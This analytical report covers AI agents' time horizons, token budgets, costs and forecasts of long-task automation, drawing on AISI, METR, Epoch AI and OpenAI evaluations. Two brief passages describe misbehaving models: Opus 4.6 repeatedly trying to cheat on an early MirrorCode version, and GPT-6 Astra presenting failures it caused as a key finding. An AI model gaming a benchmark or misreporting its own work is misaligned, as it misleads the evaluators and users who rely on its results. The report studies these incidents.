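AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete solutions. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

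In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that six reflects a higher success rate than three. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would finish three or fewer about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. The newer version also solved AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had solved it before.

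AISI's evidence is mixed on whether 100 million tokens is enough. In April it found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues later applied their plateau test to five models and found that three were still improving. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get further, and the newer Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, just short of all 32 steps.

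That plateau is weak evidence because it comes from one task with five runs per model. Five runs contain 160 steps, so one extra step in one run between 50 million and 100 million tokens would give a slope of about 2 and fail the test. Mythos Preview must have passed because none of its runs completed another step. But any run that had already finished had no steps left to complete. If three of the five had finished, in line with AISI's six out of ten, the plateau depends on two runs that got stuck. That hardly contradicts AISI's view that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

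A larger budget might be less useful against a real company. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalise models for actions that would set off security alerts. A longer run involves more actions, which would give defenders more chances to notice it and shut it down.

### MirrorCode

The largest budgets are in programming. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, tests whether a model can rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The model can run the original program, read its documentation and see some example tests. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 target programs, including command-line tools, cryptography software and interpreters for programming languages.

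A solution counts only if its output exactly matches the original program's on every test, and each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. To stop models from memorising the right outputs, Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden and scores the code on a separate system without the original program. Opus 4.6 had often tried to cheat on an early version of the benchmark, but when Epoch AI told an agent to cheat on the current version, it never succeeded.

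The best-known target is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251. Its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case involving date annotations. This is a failure under the official rule, but Epoch AI treats the result as almost perfect.

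*Links for 2026-04-12* (axisofordinary, 2026) reported that in Epoch AI's first experiments, in April 2026, models were still progressing on the harder tasks when they ran out of tokens. It predicted from these unfinished runs that, with a larger budget, Opus 4.6 would plausibly have rebuilt the hardest program described, the Pkl programming language. In July, Import AI (2026) reported that the hardest tasks in the MirrorCode benchmark remained unsolved. It also quoted the benchmark's creators as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

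In its paper, Epoch AI allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, except on the largest programs, and set no time limit. Its public leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days. The time limit could matter more than the token limit, because one run on a very large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. On the leaderboard, that run would have ended after seven days, however many tokens it had left. The leaderboard also leaves out the smallest programs and uses fewer programming languages, so Epoch AI warns against comparing leaderboard scores with those in the paper.

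MirrorCode shows that models can use enormous token budgets on some work, but its tasks are unusually well suited to them. The model can use the original program to find out anything about what the new one should do, and a testing tool lets it check its code any number of times. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* quotes a reply from a METR employee, who called the tasks less representative than those in METR's existing suite and said that models had partly saturated them during development. The programs are also open source, so the models had probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they did not seem to remember and failed on others they did seem to remember. It concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but can't rule out some effect.

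### METR's checks on its own token limits

On METR's software tasks, extra tokens seem to matter much less. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic describes one of the organization's checks on its token limits.

Jurkovic tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 would have longer horizons with their companies' coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, than with METR's own scaffolds. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million. Neither model did significantly better with its company's agent. In repeated resamples of the data, Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold 50.7% of the time, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex 14.5% of the time.

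Those results would have been misleading if the commercial agents had needed more tokens, so Jurkovic plotted performance against token use. The curve for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so Jurkovic repeated the measurement with a budget of 32 million. The preliminary horizon "barely changed", and Jurkovic concluded that the token budget was probably not a major factor.

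By the test that McFadyen and colleagues used, the same model was still improving on AISI's cyber tasks between 25 million and 50 million tokens. Part of the difference may come from how runs end. AISI told models whether they had succeeded, so a model with a wrong answer had a signal to keep working. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step, and submitted it without trying anything else. A larger budget can't help a run that ends this way. Jurkovic thinks that prompts encouraging agents not to give up early could moderately improve their results.

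The type of work probably matters too. McFadyen and colleagues also saw almost no gain on SWE-Bench Pro, even though half of their runs included feedback. AISI cites METR's results as a sign that its own findings may not apply to all software engineering.

Jurkovic's check covered one model with one scaffold. It is good evidence that 8 million tokens was enough for Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, but it doesn't show that the same budget would be enough for a newer model on tasks that take people weeks.

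The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), points out that METR published its curve for GPT-5 partly to show that it might have stopped the runs too soon. Some models' curves looked flat for a long stretch and then rose sharply at the end, because the models did not submit their answers until they had almost run out of tokens. They had probably been making progress all along, so an evaluator who stopped during the flat stretch would have mistaken it for a plateau.

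### Whether longer horizons cost too much

A budget large enough to show what a model can do can still be too expensive for anyone to use. To examine this, Ord calculated an hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon by the horizon in hours. If the horizon and the cost of such a task both triple, the hourly cost stays the same and the model remains as competitive with people as before. If the cost rises faster than the horizon, models will reach each new task length before they are affordable for tasks that long.

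Ord could not answer the question from METR's total spending, because METR often runs models well past the point where they stop improving. He instead marked two points on each model's curve in METR's chart of horizon against spending per task. The first is the sweet spot, where the hourly cost is lowest, and the second is the saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

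The sweet spot corresponds to an elasticity of 1 and the saturation point to an elasticity of 0.1. The best models on AISI's cyber tasks had an average elasticity of 0.65 between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, and were past the sweet spot for most of that range but apparently still far from saturation. At an elasticity of 0.1, quadrupling the budget would lengthen the horizon by about 15%, so Jurkovic's result for Opus 4.5 fits a model at or beyond its saturation point.

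Ord put the cost of a human software engineer at $120 an hour. At their sweet spots, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Near their longest tasks, they cost far more:

- Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau.
- GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks.
- o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

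Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord saw this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending accounted for part of METR's trend. But the high figures for OpenAI's models puzzled Ord, who noted that METR had estimated their prices from those of o1, an especially expensive model.

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting*, a reply to Ord, used METR's data on individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the cost of successful runs with the cost of paying a person for the same task. For tasks near each model's 50% horizon, current frontier models cost about 3% as much as people, and the ratio had not risen as models improved.

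The reply also tested how much slower progress would look under a strict spending limit. It calculated the longest task that each model had at least a 50% chance of completing within a given share of the human cost. Since 2024, that task length had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was a quarter of the human cost, a thirty-second of it, or there was no limit.

The disagreement comes mostly from how Ord calculated hourly cost. To reach a horizon of one to two hours on METR's chart, GPT-5 needs a spending limit of more than $10 per task, but its typical success on a task of that length cost only $1.29. The limit has to be so high because a model's 50% horizon also depends on its successes on much longer tasks. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. According to the reply, this overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of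 9 to 64, depending on the model, which is enough noise to hide or create a trend.

Ord's figures are a poor guide to the average cost of a model's work, but they are still useful for choosing a token budget, because the budget has to cover the most expensive tasks the model can complete.

The 3% figure leaves out failed runs, which by definition are half of all runs at a 50% horizon. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, each success costs 6% of what a person would charge. If a failed run costs five times as much, because the model keeps going until its budget runs out, each success costs 18%. When the reply included failures, the cost rose noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3 and changed little for most other models. Paying people to check the results adds a further cost, which can be large for work without automatic tests.

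MirrorCode gives a similar result for a much longer task. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, 2 to 17 weeks of full-time work on gotree would cost $9,600 to $82,000. Opus 4.7's successful run cost $251, or 0.3% to 2.6% of that. This is one run on a task that suits models well, but it shows that a very large token budget can still be cheap compared with wages.

Token prices are also falling much faster than wages could rise. *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (gu-log, 2026), a blog post, describes how Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI used FrontierMath results to answer Ord. At the rate in the title, even o3's $350 an hour, probably an overestimate, would fall below the human rate of $120 within six to eight months. The decline is for a fixed level of performance, so the newest models may remain expensive on their hardest tasks. The evidence suggests that high costs can delay the use of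 a new ability by months, but it doesn't suggest that they explain the growth in time horizons.

### Choosing a budget before paying for it

For its planned "minimum informative budgets", AISI checks whether a model's reach has stopped growing. Reach is a better guide than the success rate, which may keep rising because the model becomes more reliable on tasks it could already do.

Doubling the token budget can produce no visible gain even when a larger increase would help. On The Last Ones, an evaluator who went from 10 million to 20 million tokens would have seen no complete solutions at either level and might have concluded that more tokens don't help, although complete solutions began to appear at larger budgets. Counting completed steps avoids this mistake, because models were getting further into the attack long before they could finish it. Evaluators can do the same on other long tasks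 if they design them with intermediate goals that a program can score.

Newer models tend to keep improving for longer, so evaluators would have to repeat the check for each new generation, which is expensive on the longest tasks. Epoch AI's leaderboard has 30 tasks with three attempts each. If all 90 attempts cost as much as the $2,600 run, testing one model would cost $234,000.

This is why AISI wants to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. The simplest way is to extend the curve. If each doubling of the token budget has added 5 points so far, the next one may add 5 more. But that assumes the suite still contains tasks the model could solve with twice the tokens, which we can't tell from the earlier part of the curve.

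*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested forecasts of AI agents' progress on research tasks, measured by the best score the agent had reached so far. The forecasters, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, saw the first 5 to 20% of a run and predicted the rest. Across 47 test tasks, none beat the assumption that the score would stay where it was. Scores rose in sudden steps separated by long flat stretches, and the language models predicted gains that did not happen. A pass-or-fail task gives a forecaster even less information, since the score is zero until the agent succeeds.

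The forecasts were more useful when they drew on several runs of the same task. The models could then rank tasks by how much room for improvement remained, and GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking score rose from 0.42 with two runs to 0.63 with eight. Forecasts based only on a description of the task had errors four to five times as large.

An evaluator could use this to spend a large budget selectively, by starting several short runs on every task and continuing only where progress seems possible. This would save the most on tasks like those in MirrorCode. But a new model may suddenly solve a task after making no progress in its early runs, as the results of Jorgensen and colleagues also suggest. To catch such cases, the evaluator would still have to run a random sample of the unpromising tasks to the full budget.

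## Forecasts built on doubling times

People mostly use doubling times to predict when AI will be able to do weeks or months of work unaided. They count the doublings between today's horizon and the task length they care about, then multiply by the doubling time. Ajeya Cotra made such a forecast in January 2026 for the end of that year, and it can already be checked against later measurements.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

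*I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains how Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon any model would have on METR's kind of software tasks. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up recently, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours.

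Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 13 months before the forecast's end date, so each of Cotra's figures implies a doubling time.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 50% horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | about 15 hours | 7.9 months |
| Median | 24 hours | 5.6 months |
| 80th percentile | about 40 hours | 4.3 months |
| New guess, March 2026 | over 100 hours | under 3 months |

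METR had already reported in its 2025 paper, though with little confidence, that task length was doubling about every four months among the newest models. At that pace, task length would have reached 46 hours, just above Cotra's 80th percentile.

In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That was 1.3 doublings in two and a half months, about three times as many as the median forecast had predicted. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally. In revising the forecast to over 100 hours, Cotra also considered the long tasks Opus 4.6 could solve and the large programs agents had written elsewhere. Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check the new guess.

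The January median was almost certainly too low. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was at least 16 hours. Even at one doubling every seven months, 16 hours would become 24 by August. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours would grow to about 90 by the end of the year, close to Cotra's second guess. But the interval around the 12-hour estimate was so wide that the same calculation gives a range of 40 to 500 hours.

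### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7 doublings from 16 hours. The table shows how long it would take to reach each length.

| Target | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 24 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| Working year | 49 months | 30 months | 25 months |

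Projected from April 2026, the length of task models can complete would reach a working month in April 2028 at the slowest of these rates and in April 2027 at the fastest. It would reach a working year in May 2030 at the slowest rate and in May 2028 at the fastest.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, models would reach tasks a working month long in 18 months if we start from the lower figure and in 7 if we start from the upper one. The choice of doubling time produces a range about as wide. For longer tasks, the gap due to the starting point stays the same, while the gap due to the doubling time grows. A good measurement of current models is therefore needed to forecast next year, but a forecast for 2030 depends mainly on the growth rate.

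### The premises behind a date

A date on which the horizon reaches a month is not yet a date on which AI can do a month of somebody's job. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Horizons keep growing at the measured rate.
2. The tasks in the suite represent the work that matters.
3. Succeeding half the time is good enough.
4. The tokens needed are affordable.

Growth could slow if it comes from something companies can increase quickly for only a few years. The best counterargument is that METR's horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, through several changes in how companies train models. The November update shows no sign of a slowdown, but a line fitted to several years of models would barely change if a slowdown had begun in the past few months.

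The strongest evidence against treating the suite as representative is Naam's finding that benchmark-based horizons are 33 to 41 times longer than those for the companies' own research. METR has answered similar criticism by arguing that messy work lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. The gap equals 5.0 to 5.4 doublings, so if METR's argument holds here, real research lags the benchmark by about 18 to 23 months at doubling times of 3.6 to 4.3 months. Naam disputes that argument too, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

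A 50% success rate is enough when a program can check the result in seconds, but too low when mistakes are expensive or hard to find. METR's 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so requiring 80% delays the date by 2.0 to 2.6 doublings, or 7 to 11 months at the same two rates. With a typical steepness of b = 0.6, requiring 99% would delay it by 7.7 doublings, or well over two years. Retrying doesn't remove the problem, because models tend to either pass a given task every time or fail it every time.

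Toby Ord argued that the hourly cost of AI agents was rising along with their horizons, but a reply based on individual runs estimated that successful runs cost about 3% of what a person would charge. A month of an engineer's time costs about $20,000 at Ord's rate of $120 an hour, while the 19-day MirrorCode run cost $2,600. Affordability looks like the safest of the four premises for software, although a model that often fails and needs careful checking could still cost more than the price of its tokens.

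An unrepresentative task suite, a higher required success rate and expensive tokens would all push the forecast date back, usually by an amount one can estimate. A lasting slowdown could push it back by decades, so the reasons for the recent speed-up are the most important part of the argument.

### Why growth sped up

If reasoning models follow a separate and steeper trend line, as Epoch AI found, the faster growth may last. Companies would have found a better way to build models, and the new rate should continue for as long as that method keeps improving.

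But Epoch AI cautions that the release dates can't show which change was responsible. Over the same few months, companies began using much more reinforcement learning, models began writing out their reasoning, and the amount of computing used to run them rose.

If reinforcement learning caused the faster growth, the speedup could be temporary. Companies started with little of this training, so they could multiply it several times a year without spending much. Once it takes up a large share of their computing, they can expand it only as fast as they add chips. Horizons would not fall, but their growth would return to a slower rate.

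If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months until nine months after Mythos Preview and then returns to 7, the horizon reaches a working month after 15 months instead of 12. It reaches a working year after 40 months instead of 25. Even an immediate slowdown would therefore change the nearer forecasts only slightly.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, gives some support to the reinforcement learning explanation. It showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not emphasised in recent training. The three measures that did accelerate rely mostly on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best.

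The flat result has two other possible explanations. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change. The limit of five attempts without tools is also tight, and AISI's experience with token budgets suggests that such limits hide part of what newer models can do.

### Growth faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect doublings to come faster and faster. In an invented example, the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. From 16 hours, models would reach a working month after about 13 months instead of 15, and a working year after 22 instead of 30. After 43 months, the horizon would be infinite, because the doubling times add up to a finite total:

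4.3 + 4.3 × 0.9 + 4.3 × 0.9² + … = 4.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 43 months

A model would have an infinite horizon if its success rate stayed at or above 50% however long the task was.

Cotra argues that this could happen because larger projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project divides fairly well, and a project that takes years of work nearly always consists of smaller pieces for different people. If the same is true for AI, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, with some planning and assigning the work and others doing the pieces.

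Cotra thinks dividing up a large project this way probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways they never write down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than any human team. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring very long tasks by how long a large team would need, which might be a better guide to their difficulty than the time one person would take.

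AI could also speed up the research that produces better AI. The two mechanisms would look the same on a chart of horizons, but only faster research would speed up the growth of models' underlying ability. If long tasks are simply easier to divide, horizons could shoot up while that ability rose at its usual pace.

Past time horizons do little to show whether growth is exponential or faster, since several accelerating curves also did well in Epoch AI's comparison. Such curves can give nearly the same forecasts for the next few months but differ by years on when models will complete tasks that take a person a working year.

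### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, originally used METR's horizons to forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, its term for an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had shortened its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Kokotajlo now required an 80% horizon of one year instead of three.

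Those assumptions give mid-2028 only if growth is faster than exponential. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February 2026. Going from one hour to a working year takes 11 doublings, or nearly four years at 4.25 months each.

By August, the forecasters had lost confidence in this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how far growth would outpace an exponential, which could change the forecast enormously. The forecasters came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the method extrapolates from how quickly that gain doubles. The new method still relies on a doubling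 time, but speeding up engineers is closer to replacing them than passing a benchmark is.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated how fast Anthropic was making progress. METR put the pace at about twice the historical rate, said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a figure that high below 4%.

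They then forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. Their methods gave these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
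| Extending the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and they urge an industry-wide pause.

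None of the simple extrapolations in the table uses a time horizon, so the new dates don't depend directly on METR's chart. But they depend heavily on METR's rough estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the true acceleration were 1.3 and AI still accounted for 80% of it, the AI-driven factor would be only about 1.2. At an acceleration of 3, it would be about 2.4. Outsiders also can't examine much of the evidence because, as Newsroom America notes, the published study is heavily redacted. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling parts.

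The faster growth in horizons also doesn't confirm that AI is speeding up research. Horizons were already doubling faster in 2024, long before AI could have done much of the research, and Lifland and colleagues used a factor of just 1.2 for May 2026 in one version of their forecast. In September, METR used tests and company information to assess whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, and thought it unlikely, though METR was uncertain.

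### Agents on OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) more directly checks the premise that benchmark tasks represent real work. OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finished research assignments without human help, and grouped the assignments by how long a person would need to do them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two of these groups.

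| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Two groups are enough to draw METR's kind of success curve, but not to test it. If the assignments typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a doubling scale, the curve gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubles every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The horizons are also far shorter than on METR's tasks, where Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. At METR's rate, that would have grown to about 56 hours by October.

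On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. The agents improved most on the longer assignments, which flattened the curve and kept the 80% horizon from rising much. This may explain much of Naam's finding that real work is falling behind the forecasts, since Naam compared 80% horizons. However, these short horizons lie far outside the range of the two groups, so the 50% figures are more reliable.

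OpenAI's staff chose the assignments, so the figures could understate progress if staff hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, or overstate it if staff have learned which jobs the agents do well. Naam also considers the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data, is far ahead of OpenAI and Google.

The kind of work affected agents' success more than its length did. Agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of assignments to write code for running models. On the October curve, task length would have to differ nearly fortyfold to produce a gap that large. A single horizon for "AI research" therefore averages jobs that agents can nearly take over with jobs they usually fail.

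### Epoch AI's own staff tasks

Epoch AI tested six models on its employees' work, using 11 realistic tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that a person who handed in any of this work would have had to revise it.

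The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

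Models that score 65% may have met the easier requirements first, so they may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job. The score also can't be converted into a time horizon. If a task has ten independent requirements and acceptable work must meet all of them, a model that meets each one 65% of the time produces acceptable work about 1% of the time. At 90% per requirement it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 97% it succeeds 74% of the time. Steady improvement can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then make a task automatable within a few model releases.

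Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the employee standard either. By October, however, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable simple chart on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped that basic task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.
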